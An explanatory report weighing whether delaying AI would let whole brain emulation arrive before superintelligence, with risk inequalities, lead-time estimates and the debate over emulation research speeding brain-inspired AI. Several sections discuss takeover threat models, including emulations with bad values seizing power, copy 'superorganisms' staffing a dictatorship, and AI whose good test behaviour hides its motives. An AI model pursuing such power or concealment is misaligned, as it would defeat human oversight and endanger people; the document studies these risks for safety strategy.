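# Whether delaying AI development would change which arrives first, superintelligence or whole brain emulation

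## What superintelligence and brain emulation are, and when a delay would change their order

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. Neither superintelligence nor an emulation of a human brain exists yet. On present trends, superintelligence will come first. Some researchers have hoped that deliberately slowing AI would let emulation arrive first, and that this would make the world safer. Whether a delay could change the order depends partly on how each technology is defined and partly on how the delay affects brain research.

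The definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to the book by Katja Grace, lists the routes Bostrom considered: AI, whole brain emulation, improved biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, met by an AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not define either term precisely, because its argument does not depend on where the line between them falls. An argument about which technology arrives first needs more precise definitions, since a looser one can move the arrival date by years.

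De novo AI, which includes today's language models, is AI that engineers design or train without copying a particular brain. Authors disagree about how to classify brain-inspired AI, often called neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from neuroscience but does not copy any one brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, treats it as a separate path. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) classifies it as AI of novel design, since part of its design does not come from the brain. The second classification works better for a question about order, because a brain-inspired system would not have any particular person's memories or character. If one became superintelligent before anyone had emulated a human, that would count as superintelligence arriving first.

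Most of the field's terms come from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The workshop covered feasibility and left out ethics and social consequences, and the roadmap mentions only in passing that AI might overtake emulation. Between 2009 and 2014, that possibility became a topic in its own right. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon asked whether anyone could make emulation come first, and said this was the part she was most uncertain about. Bostrom's book took up the same question and, according to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, reached no firm conclusion on whether promoting emulation would help. Interest returned when many people began to expect AGI sooner. In *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, Duettmann and Sandberg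 (2023) describe a meeting of thirty researchers near Oxford on whether a concerted effort could still achieve emulation in time. They thought the strategy viable only if AGI was not extremely close, if money and effort could speed up emulation, and if hurrying created no new dangers.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. A laptop can run games written for an old console if a program on it reproduces the logic of the console's processor and memory. Sandberg and Bostrom carried the idea over to brains and gave it a formal statement. Take a system with an internal state x(t) that changes by a rule f and produces outputs by a rule g:

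x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

where I is the input. A second system, with its own rules F and G, *simulates* the first if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs, and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The extra requirement rules out a model that gets the right answers by a different internal process.

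No brain model could strictly meet even the weaker standard for long, because three neurons are enough to produce chaotic behaviour, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. A copy that met this test would do something the original might have done, though perhaps not what the original did.

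*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, however, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far less information than would be needed to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. A chatbot that imitates a particular person is therefore a simulation, however convincing it is, and its arrival would not mean that emulation had arrived.

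An emulator needs recordings of neural activity, a connectome (a map of all the neurons and the connections between them), and a functional model (the rules for how neurons respond to their inputs and how their connections change). Researchers make the recordings in a living animal. They make the map after death by preserving the brain, cutting it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, imaging the slices and tracing each neuron through them. They then fit the functional model to both kinds of data, run it on a computer, and connect it to a real or virtual body. The 2008 roadmap instead listed scanning, interpretation of the scans, and simulation. Researchers have since added live recording as a separate requirement because a wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or with what timing they act. Zanichelli and colleagues report that data sets with both the wiring and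 the activity of the same individual are exceptionally rare.

Whole brain emulation is a separate route because it does not require a theory of intelligence. In principle, it is enough to know the brain's parts and the local rules by which they affect one another. This approach assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the finer workings make no difference to behaviour, much as one can copy a computer's logic without tracking the currents in its wires. Their roadmap lists eleven levels, from abstract information processing down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most workshop participants placed the necessary detail somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two hoped that a coarser level would be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would have to go down to protein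 complexes. The 2025 report still treats the question as unresolved. If there is no level below which detail stops mattering, emulation is infeasible, and no delay would change the order.

### Four endpoints that forecasts confuse

A forecast of "brain emulation" may refer to any of four achievements, and they could lie decades apart.

The least demanding standard for emulation is a brain model that runs for a few seconds and produces recognisable activity. In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a start-up, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes about 140,000 simplified neurons, wired according to the fly connectome, that exchange signals with a virtual body every 15 milliseconds. The model largely lacks plasticity, the changes in connections with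 experience that learning and memory depend on. Lifelike movement on a screen is also weak evidence of emulation. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a reply to the announcement, points out that the virtual body already had trained controllers for walking and grooming, so a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar) would have produced much the same video. In an experiment described in The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington got a network based on a worm's connectome to drive a fly's body.

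A brain model that can learn is much harder to build than one that can't. Zanichelli and colleagues grade learning by the timescale it covers, from none through seconds and days to years. A human brain model with frozen connections might answer a question as a person would but form no lasting memory of being asked, which would make it useless for most work.

Next is a generic human brain, which Sandberg and Bostrom call a "species generic" emulation. It has the full range of typical human behaviour and learning but not the life history of any particular person. Eth places it between brain-inspired AI and emulation proper. The first attempts at emulation may well produce this kind of mind, whether or not anyone wants it. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom expected a cruder technique to produce a distorted, somewhat human mind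 before anyone could copy a person faithfully.

The most demanding of the four is the emulation of a particular person. By the roadmap's criterion, it keeps most of the original brain's memories and skills, and its activity resembles that brain's more than any other's. The roadmap lists, but sets aside, the questions of whether it would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

This report compares the arrival of superintelligence with that of a *working human emulation*, a model of a human brain that can learn and go on thinking as a person does. The emulation doesn't have to copy a particular person, but it must run for more than a brief period. Anyone relying on the character of someone they trust would need a faithful copy of that person, which may take longer.

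### Where the two technologies overlap

Bostrom listed emulation as a route to superintelligence because of its potential speed. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage in which he calls an emulation on fast hardware the simplest example of a speed superintelligence. It could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon at ten thousand times human speed, and do a thousand years of thinking in a working day at a million times.

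Copying emulations is another way to reach superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5* explains that Bostrom's category of collective superintelligence covers large numbers of lesser minds working together, and one good emulation could become a million for the price of the hardware. How much the copies would add is disputed. A commenter on the same page argued that important discoveries per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, so more minds add little unless they are also better organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. Neither side had data that could settle the question, and a million copies of one mind would in any case coordinate differently from a million strangers.

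A fast or widely copied emulation might therefore be a superintelligence as soon as it is switched on, so the question of which comes first would have no clear answer. Comparing emulation only with *de novo* superintelligence, meaning one built from scratch, avoids most of this problem. The distinction also reflects a real difference, since Eth argues that the brain's architecture limits how far an emulation can improve, while a mind built from scratch has no such limit.

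Whole brain emulation also has no sharp boundary. In a reply to Katja Grace in the 2014 reading group, AI researcher Paul Christiano described a continuum between copying a brain in detail and learning useful principles from it. He thought emulation proper was somewhat unlikely because partial success could produce brain-inspired AI instead.

### The order condition

Let A be the year in which de novo superintelligence would arrive if nobody intervened. Let D be the delay, the number of years by which a deliberate policy postpones it. Let W(D) be the year in which a working human emulation arrives under that policy. The order changes only if

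A + D > W(D).

It is tempting to treat W as fixed and to conclude that the delay need only exceed the gap, the number of years by which superintelligence would otherwise have come first. But the gap is W(0) − A, and with that substitution the condition reads

D > gap + [W(D) − W(0)].

The term in brackets is the time that emulation itself loses because of the policy.

Delaying AI development would probably slow brain emulation too if it held back the AI tools used in brain research or the chips that run them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, faster electron microscopes and AI-driven tracing cut the cost of reconstructing one neuron from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. They expect scaling to mammalian brains to depend on further improvements in AI. Respondents to an expert survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025),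 also thought that AI could bring emulation forward.

Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence would arrive in year 10 and emulation 20 years later, in year 30. Delaying superintelligence by 25 years would move it to year 35. If emulation still arrived in year 30, it would come first by five years. But if the same policy also delayed emulation by ten years, to year 40, superintelligence would still come first by five years. At that rate, each year of delay to superintelligence sets emulation back 0.4 years, so the delay would have to exceed 20 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or a little over 33 years, for emulation to come first. If each year of delay set emulation back a full year, no delay would be long enough.

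The bracketed term could also be negative. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so W might come earlier if even a few engineers and a little money moved into the field from a paused AI industry, though nobody has shown that this would happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that progress and stagnation in deep learning may not affect emulation dates symmetrically, so an estimate of how much a boom would speed up emulation may not show how much a slowdown would delay it.

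A short gap between the two arrivals can also be misleading. Superintelligence might work out how to emulate a brain within a year or two of its own arrival. A three-year delay would then not change the order, even though it is longer than the gap, because emulation would be delayed too. The order depends on how fast people could develop emulation with the AI that the policy still allows.

Since A and W are both uncertain, the answer can only be a probability. The two dates are also correlated, because better chips and software bring both closer. Some proposals, however, fix one side of the inequality. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for slowing AI research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040. That target sets A + D at 2040 whatever A is, so emulation would come first only if someone had a working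 human emulation before then.

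## Arguments about which should come first for safety

Delaying AI long enough for emulation to arrive first would be worthwhile only if that order were safer. Much of the argument that it would be safer goes back to a talk that Anna Salamon prepared with Carl Shulman and gave in 2011 at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time.

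In the abstract of her talk, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported that the "vast majority" of workshop participants informally polled at the 2009 Singularity Summit thought emulation would allow a safer entry to AGI. She gave no figures, and people who choose to attend a workshop at a futurist conference are not a sample of experts, so the poll shows little more than that the view was popular in a small circle.

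### What emulations might make easier

Salamon described both today's world and a world with emulations as unstable. Either could end in one of four lasting states: totalitarianism, human extinction, an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise of self-improving AI) that people control, or one that they fail to control. On this view, emulation is worth having first if it makes a controlled explosion more likely.

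Her main reason was that emulations would be fairly predictable. An AI could have any of an enormous range of goals, most of which would leave no room for people, whereas a copy of a person starts out with that person's attachments. Duettmann and Sandberg put the point more strongly in their workshop report, describing emulation as software that is aligned with humans (its goals match what people want) simply because it comes directly from human brains. Salamon was more guarded, and illustrated the drawback of human values with a picture of marching soldiers.

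Institutions could also prepare for emulations years before the first one ran, because psychologists and economists already know a good deal about how people respond to incentives. They could decide whom to scan and what would give the copies a reason to keep to their roles. It is hard to write rules for an AI whose psychology nobody knows yet. Salamon also suggested that operators could test an emulation, restore it to a saved state and test it again until they could predict its behaviour in a narrow job. She allowed that moral objections might rule this out, and *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that such treatment would gravely wrong a conscious emulation.

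Coordination might also be easier with emulation. In a race to build de novo AI, developers can gain time by skipping safety work. Emulation developers seem to have less reason to do this, since a copy that works at all should have motives fairly close to the original person's. But this may be too hopeful. *Superintelligence 27* includes the objection that copying someone's values might take higher fidelity than making a copy that can do paid work. A developer in a hurry could then stop at a copy that was competent but not much like the person in character.

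The remaining advantages concern the AI that emulations would build. Faster computers let people create AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. Emulations would speed up along with the hardware, so from their point of view computers would not be getting faster. They would have more thinking time for each unit of computing power, and Salamon expected this to favour theory over trial and error. Emulations could also supervise later AI systems at high speed and in large numbers, which biological humans cannot do.

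### How much time a lead would buy

Salamon gave the example of a developer with a four-year lead in emulation, which she said was the United States' lead over the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the developer ran its emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of their own time to work on safe AI before anyone caught up. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gave a more extreme example, in which a six-month lead at 100,000 times human speed comes to 50,000 years.

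Both figures depend almost entirely on the assumed speed. By a rough 2026 estimate, a detailed emulation could run at only about five times human speed, which would reduce Salamon's 4,000 years to 20 and Bostrom's 50,000 to two and a half. Twenty years of research would still be worth having, but governments that could delay AI for 20 years would give every biological researcher in the field the same amount of time, with no need for emulations.

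Copying could make up for some of the lost speed. If there were enough money to run them, a thousand copies working for four years at five times human speed would do 20,000 person-years of work. Each copy would still experience only 20 years, so copying would help much more with problems that can be divided into separate parts than with problems in which each idea depends on the last.

The developer would also need a lead over de novo AI, not just over rival emulation projects. If emulation came first because of a moratorium on AI, and the moratorium collapsed two years later, emulated researchers running at five times human speed would have had ten years of their own time, however far behind the other emulation projects were.

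### Two dangerous transitions

Salamon conceded that emulations would probably go on to create AGI. If biological researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can do it faster, unless research somehow stops for good. This point is central to Bostrom's case against relying on emulation. He argued that mature AI would be the more powerful technology and would make emulations obsolete for almost every purpose, but not the reverse. Humanity may therefore face one dangerous transition if AI comes first, but if emulation comes first, it faces the arrival of emulation and then of AI.

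Let a be the probability of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) if AI comes first. Let e be the probability that the arrival of emulation causes such a catastrophe, and b the probability that AI later causes one in a world that has survived emulation. Emulation first is safer only if

e + (1 − e)b < a,  which means  b < (a − e)/(1 − e).

If a is 0.30 and e is 0.10, then b must be below 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.22. Emulations would have to cut the danger from AI by about a quarter to offset the danger they brought. These numbers, like the others in the table, are invented for illustration.

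| AI risk if AI comes first (a) | Risk from emulation itself (e) | Later AI risk must be below (b) | Cut in AI risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 5% |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 26% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 58% |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 3% |

The bottom row explains much of the disagreement. Someone who thinks AI will very probably end in catastrophe needs only a slight improvement in the safety of later AI to prefer emulation first, because they see little chance of a good outcome to lose. Someone who puts the risks from AI and from emulation at 10 per cent each would gain no safety from emulation first, even if it made later AI perfectly safe. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without numbers. He thought b would probably be lower than a, but that the total risk was "very unclear", and that only people quite pessimistic about biological humanity's ability to manage AI should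 find emulation first attractive.

There are three reasons to expect b to fall. Emulations would narrow the difference in speed and numbers between AI and its supervisors, although Bostrom gave this little weight because the remaining difference could be wide. A society with emulations would also have had to learn to police large computers, if only to stop people from stealing or enslaving copies. And companies might want AI less if emulations could already do much of the same work. But b could also rise, because a faster-growing economy would have more to spend on AI and rapid social change could leave governments less able to deal with it.

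Arguments of this kind can show which factors matter and where reasoning skips a step. For example, the inequality shows that "emulations are human, so they are safer" is incomplete even if emulations are safer than AI, because AI still comes afterwards. The arguments cannot determine the sizes of a, b and e, and nobody has evidence from which to measure them. *Superintelligence 27* also warns against brittle arguments, and many on this subject fit that description. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about one in three.

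### How dangerous emulation would be in itself

One common reason for expecting e to be small is that emulation would change the world gradually. Bostrom saw no clear reason to expect gradual change. Emulations would use computing power less efficiently than AI, which might slow the change. But a slower change would also make it more likely that many competing powers emerged, and he doubted that this was desirable. *Superintelligence 27* adds that emulation might arrive unusually abruptly, because an almost complete brain model may be of little use, while a complete one could replace workers in most occupations.

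Whether the change is gradual may depend on when emulation arrives. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would spread its effects over a longer period. They also suggested, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since there would then be more emulations at the start.

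This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Salamon's example. Slow hardware makes the arrival of emulation less abrupt, but it also removes most of the subjective time that emulated researchers were supposed to gain. In the calculation, lower speed reduces e and raises b. The way a delay changes the order of arrival also matters. If AI stands still while chips keep improving for decades, the first emulations will run on fast hardware and their effects will be sudden. Eckersley and Sandberg's argument therefore favours speeding up emulation over simply waiting for it.

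They thought much would also depend on computer security. If owners can protect their computing power, emulation looks comparatively safe, and publishing the methods openly makes it safer. If processing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states, and openness could make matters worse. They tentatively favoured the first view and recommended open research.

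Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described a danger that could arise even if every early emulation were a faithful copy of a decent person. An employer could save a worker's state when the worker was most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Most people would refuse to live like this, but some might accept it, for instance because they cared more about a project than about any one copy of themselves, or thought deletion was no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman called a group of such copies a superorganism.

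Competition would favour these groups. Employers could keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of the hardware, at which point even a modest advantage in productivity would let one lineage displace the others entirely. A country could forbid the practice, but if economies were doubling every few weeks, it would soon be much weaker than a country that allowed it. Shulman also imagined a war in which the attacker destroys its enemy but loses 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. A society of individuals would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace the lost copies as soon as it had new hardware, so it would have much less reason to avoid such a war.

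Shulman thought that superorganisms would make a takeover by emulations with bad values more likely, and that they could staff the police and army of a permanent dictatorship. But he thought they could also help two states that distrusted each other enforce a treaty, using joint teams of inspectors with copies loyal to each side. Regularly restoring the inspectors to a saved state would keep them from carrying secrets home. The same technique could enforce limits on AI, or stop the competition that produced the superorganisms. Much would then depend on who the first emulations were, and Shulman recommended selecting, testing and cultivating them with great care.

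People who agree on what such a world would look like can still disagree about whether it would be good. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson judged the emulations' society favourably, though he expected them to work long hours for subsistence wages. He also expected some biological humans to live on investment income. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a Scientific American guest post on the book, calls this too optimistic, since much cleverer emulations should find a way to take that income. The post also points out that Hanson's emulations would live in a few very large cities, where a handful of bombs could kill most of them.

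### Whether emulated people could do the job

Salamon's argument needs emulations that are sane, trustworthy and useful enough to make later AI safer. There are doubts on each count.

An emulation's sanity would depend on plasticity, the least understood part of the functional model. Small chemical changes can have large effects on a person. Benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a variant of a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. An error in an emulation's learning rules could act like a drug that never wears off. The emulation might talk sensibly for a few minutes and then drift into something like drunkenness or psychosis. Engineers could detect and correct the worst failures, but slow changes in judgement would be harder to find, and those matter most in an emulation that has to supervise AI for years.

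Engineers building an emulation would be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain with machine learning, training the missing parts until the whole model performed well. The essay *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* explains that this weakens the safety case for emulation, because training rewards any components that work, and many of those will not be the ones a human brain uses. The result could pass for a person over 30 seconds but gradually become something else as its inhuman learning rules took effect. The essay's main objection to emulation research is that it would help AI developers before an emulation was finished. It still considers a true human emulation mostly aligned and probably worth the risk, so safety would depend more on how faithfully the emulation copied a human brain than on human nature.

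Bostrom was less sure about human nature. Developers would presumably choose exceptionally good people to copy, but it is hard to predict how a good person would behave after being moved to an alien environment, made far more intelligent and offered a chance to rule the world. Experience with ordinary people also provides little evidence about how a mind responds to enhancement, and AI that careful programmers had designed for the purpose might respond more predictably to modification than a brain would. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 27*, one reader proposed emulating elephants because they are intelligent and do not hunt, and another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

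Emulating many people would provide some protection, since the others could restrain one who turned out badly. This would not help much if a flaw in the emulation software affected all of them.

Experience with language models has raised a more recent doubt. Developers can inspect the models' internal states, and by the time anyone emulates a human, people will have spent far more effort on testing and aligning AI than on emulations. An aligned AI might then deserve more trust than an emulated person. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to shut down advanced AI development, counter that even an AI trained to sound human differs enormously from people in how it thinks and what drives it. They make this argument in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

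Whether emulations would be safer than AI depends partly on whether researchers know how to align AI and can tell that they have succeeded. If they do, the case for doubting that emulations are safer is strongest, but researchers also hardly need emulations to make AI safe. If they don't, an AI's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of its motives, and a faithful copy of someone with a long record of decency looks safer.

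Purpose-built AI would do most intellectual work more cheaply than an emulation, so emulations would be useful only for tasks that need a particular person or human values. They may not be necessary even for those tasks, because language models trained on human writing already represent people's moral judgements in detail, and researchers can interview living people instead of destructively scanning their brains. An emulation could instead be the starting point for an aligned superintelligence, but making a person vastly more intelligent would be a much greater intervention than the chemical changes that already alter personality. Designers might find its effects harder to interpret than those of changes to an artificial system whose structure they had chosen.

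These points matter less under a strict moratorium. If the policy kept AI well below human level, emulated researchers would compete with biological ones, and a modest gain in speed or the ability to copy the best people could be valuable. If it allowed AI to approach human level and stopped only superintelligence, the permitted systems could probably do most of what emulations could do. The strictest limits would therefore make emulation most useful, but they would also be the hardest to maintain.

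### Other uses of the same delay

The comparison so far has been between emulation arriving first and AI arriving on its present course, but a delay long enough to change the order would also directly change the risk from AI. Bostrom expected that risk to decline over several decades, mainly because researchers would have more time to work on what he called the control problem, and perhaps also because people would become better at cooperating and at thinking about global risks.

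Emulation has to reduce risk by more than delay alone would. Suppose waiting would reduce AI risk from 0.30 to 0.20. With e still at 0.10, emulation first is safer only if b is below about 0.11, half the earlier threshold. Some of the fall in b would come from the extra years of research, which would benefit the later AI either way, but emulations would have to produce the rest.

Delaying AI has its own dangers. Bostrom distinguished step risks, which come from making a transition, from state risks, which build up while the world stays in a dangerous condition. He thought current state risks were so low that a ten-year delay would add very little danger. *Superintelligence 27* reports that Kenzi Amodei disagreed, citing the absence of visible alien civilisations. Something seems to stop life from spreading through space, and it is probably not runaway AI, because that would spread visibly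 too. If the obstacle lies ahead of humanity, other risks may be greater than Bostrom supposed, and delay more dangerous. The argument is weak if the obstacle is already in the past, for example in the origin of life.

Extra years of alignment research help most if the main obstacle is a shortage of time. Yudkowsky and Soares think the main obstacle is instead that today's researchers are not good enough at telling a real solution from one that only seems right. They also think an error in aligning a superintelligence would leave no second chance. If they are right, emulating these researchers at five times the speed would not be enough, because the emulations would have more time to think but would be prone to the same mistakes.

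Bostrom, in a 2014 article in The Conversation, called enhancing biological intelligence "perhaps the most attractive path" to superintelligence, with genetic engineering and better institutions as possible means. He accepted that smarter people would also build AI sooner. In his book he argued that enhancement might still be worthwhile because alignment depends more on foresight and theoretical insight than AI development does, so greater intelligence should speed up alignment more.

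Yudkowsky and Soares also consider enhancement the most promising of the options they know of, though they want governments to explore several and are very unsure it would work. They envision people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann, with the same basic brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. They concede that such a group might try to seize power, and propose reducing the danger by choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and placing them in well-designed institutions.

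Enhancing human intelligence requires neither a whole-brain scan nor a complete functional model of the brain, and it produces no copies that could drive wages down to subsistence. But it would not remove the need for a long halt to AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even many enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment, and they want AI companies shut down first. If enhancement relied on genetic selection before birth, the researchers would also have to grow up and be educated, so a 20-year halt would end before most of them had started work.

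## Arguments that emulation research would bring AI sooner

Someone who wants emulation to arrive first can delay AI, speed up emulation, or do both. The main objection to speeding up emulation is that the same research could produce brain-inspired AI. AI developers may well finish first, because they can borrow whichever of the brain's mechanisms are useful, while an emulation needs every mechanism that matters.

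In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom counted this spillover as a benefit. They wrote that brain-inspired engineering based on partial results would be useful for pattern recognition, AI and brain-computer interfaces. By 2014, Bostrom treated the spillover as a reason for caution.

To take invented figures, suppose superintelligence would arrive 20 years before a working human emulation, and extra money for emulation research would bring the emulation forward by 8 years and superintelligence forward by 3. The gap would shrink by the difference, to 15 years. Superintelligence would still arrive first, leaving three fewer years for alignment research. Unless the extra money and any delay to AI together close the whole gap, those lost years may be the main effect on the risk from AI.

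### How partial success could help AI developers

Developers of brain-inspired AI can use an emulation project's scans, experiments and computer models long before the project can emulate a person. If neuroscientists worked out how the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) learns from experience, an AI company could program the same rule into a network of its own design and use ordinary machine learning for the rest. It could do this without scanning a human brain and mapping its 86 billion neurons, which the emulation team would still have to do.

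In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this kind of link technology coupling, meaning that work on one technology tends to produce another. In his article for The Conversation, he predicted that emulation projects would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before they produced even a crude, distorted human mind. He disliked that prospect because developers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. He preferred AI derived from mathematical principles, which he compared to working out exam answers oneself, and he compared brain-inspired AI to copying a classmate's.

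The essay *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, uses the coupling to argue against the whole research programme. A finished human emulation would be very valuable, but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would do harm, because AI developers would use the partial results. A programme that makes real progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish. The percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows where the harmful range begins.

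The essay discusses several ways a project might avoid this. The project could work in secret, but it would have to keep a large effort from leaking for years, until it was finished. It could copy the brain without trying to understand it, perhaps by simulating every atom. In practice, researchers would still have to build and test small models along the way, and a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. One commenter on the essay added that even the fastest computers cannot run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating its chip transistor by transistor, so an efficient emulation depends on understanding the algorithm. A project could also leave out plasticity, but language models can already do most of what an emulation with frozen connections could do.

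Some companies would want the partial results. According to the essay, a company called Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to collect brain data to help find the brain's "core algorithm". That shows demand for such an algorithm, though not that anyone is close to finding it.

The argument depends on progress being gradual. If a scanning project produced almost no usable data until its last stage and then all of it at once, AI developers would have little to take from it. The essay accepts that emulation research might then be beneficial, but calls such a jump very unlikely. It also says that racing to finish an emulation might make sense if another group had already worked out the dangerous algorithms but not yet built a dangerous AI, because the emulation project would then have less left to reveal.

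### The 2011 workshop

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, held a two-day strategy workshop after its 2011 Singularity Summit. As with the 2009 poll, a futurist conference had brought the participants together. The organisers treated them as an expert panel, had them weigh the arguments for and against promoting emulation, and reported their collective best guess, which put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 per cent if de novo AI came first.

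Even so, the workshop concluded that humanity should not accelerate emulation-related technology, because doing so would, "if anything", bring machine superintelligence sooner, and an earlier arrival seemed to lower the chance of a good outcome. The workshop's report called this consideration a tiebreaker and admitted "many shortcomings" in how the organisers had elicited opinions. The conclusion is therefore evidence of which way a group of worried people leaned, but it is little evidence of how many years sooner emulation research might bring superintelligence.

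Yudkowsky wrote that the main surprise of the post-summit workshops was that "literally everyone" wished uploads could come before AGI. The participants did not think faithful uploads would be less trustworthy than AI. They worried that the easier steps towards uploading would also lead to brain-inspired AI with neither a human upbringing nor faithful human emotions, and they saw no way to get uploads without getting that AI first. Someone replied that the risk had to be compared with the alternative, because emulation research might be risky and still be a better bet than hoping that a safe AI project would beat all the careless ones.

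One reader of the workshop's report doubted that brain-inspired AI would come before whole brain emulation. Good models of single neurons will exist before a whole emulation, the reader argued, but building intelligence from neurons might be as hard as building it from transistors. Another reader answered that evolution has already adapted neurons for intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to arrange them, and that some of its subsystems are simple enough to copy early.

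A reader also objected that the workshop's reasoning applied at least as strongly to AI. If an earlier superintelligence is more dangerous, nobody should accelerate de novo AI either. The institute agreed and noted that two of its earlier papers had already recommended against accelerating it. So the workshop did not support building AI first. The reader also suggested looking for areas of emulation research that would contribute little to brain-inspired AI, and expected these to be easier to find than areas of AI theory that would help only safe AI.

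### Which parts of neuroscience would help AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, tries to identify such an area in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023). He distinguishes the parts of the brain that learn from the parts that set the goals for that learning. On his theory, the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large-scale learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, including those behind hunger and human social instincts.

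Understanding how the cortex learns would help people build AGI, while understanding the hypothalamus and brainstem might show them how to make an AGI compassionate. Byrnes wants neuroscientists to work out the hypothalamus and brainstem first, ideally long before the cortex. He complains that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms instead study the learning systems, which he also thinks are easier to understand because the cortex is fairly uniform.

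Connectomics, the mapping of neural connections, could help correct this. A map of an adult cortex mostly records what the animal has learned, like the weights of a trained neural network, and gives only indirect evidence of how it learned. Researchers also already have a huge literature on the cortex and a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. In the hypothalamus, by contrast, each circuit has its own job and its own wiring, so a map is much more informative. A commenter who defended this view under the essay against emulation research estimated that the innate drives involve a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that laboratories carefully characterise about ten a year, a rate at which the work would take centuries.

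In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne make a similar case for mapping whole mammalian brains. The fragments of cortex mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. Those structures might offer clues about how to design an AI's goals. Developers now rely heavily on people's ratings of a model's answers, which shape its outward behaviour but may leave its internal drives unexamined.

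The essay questions whether connectomics is safe. A published mouse connectome could make it much easier to build a working model of the mouse cortex, which someone else could then enlarge and train. Defenders of connectomics reply that a whole-brain map would add little to what smaller studies have already shown about the cortex. Neither side has a test that would settle the matter, but experience with language models favours the defenders. AI researchers can read every weight and activation in a language model, and this has not given them a general theory of how it thinks.

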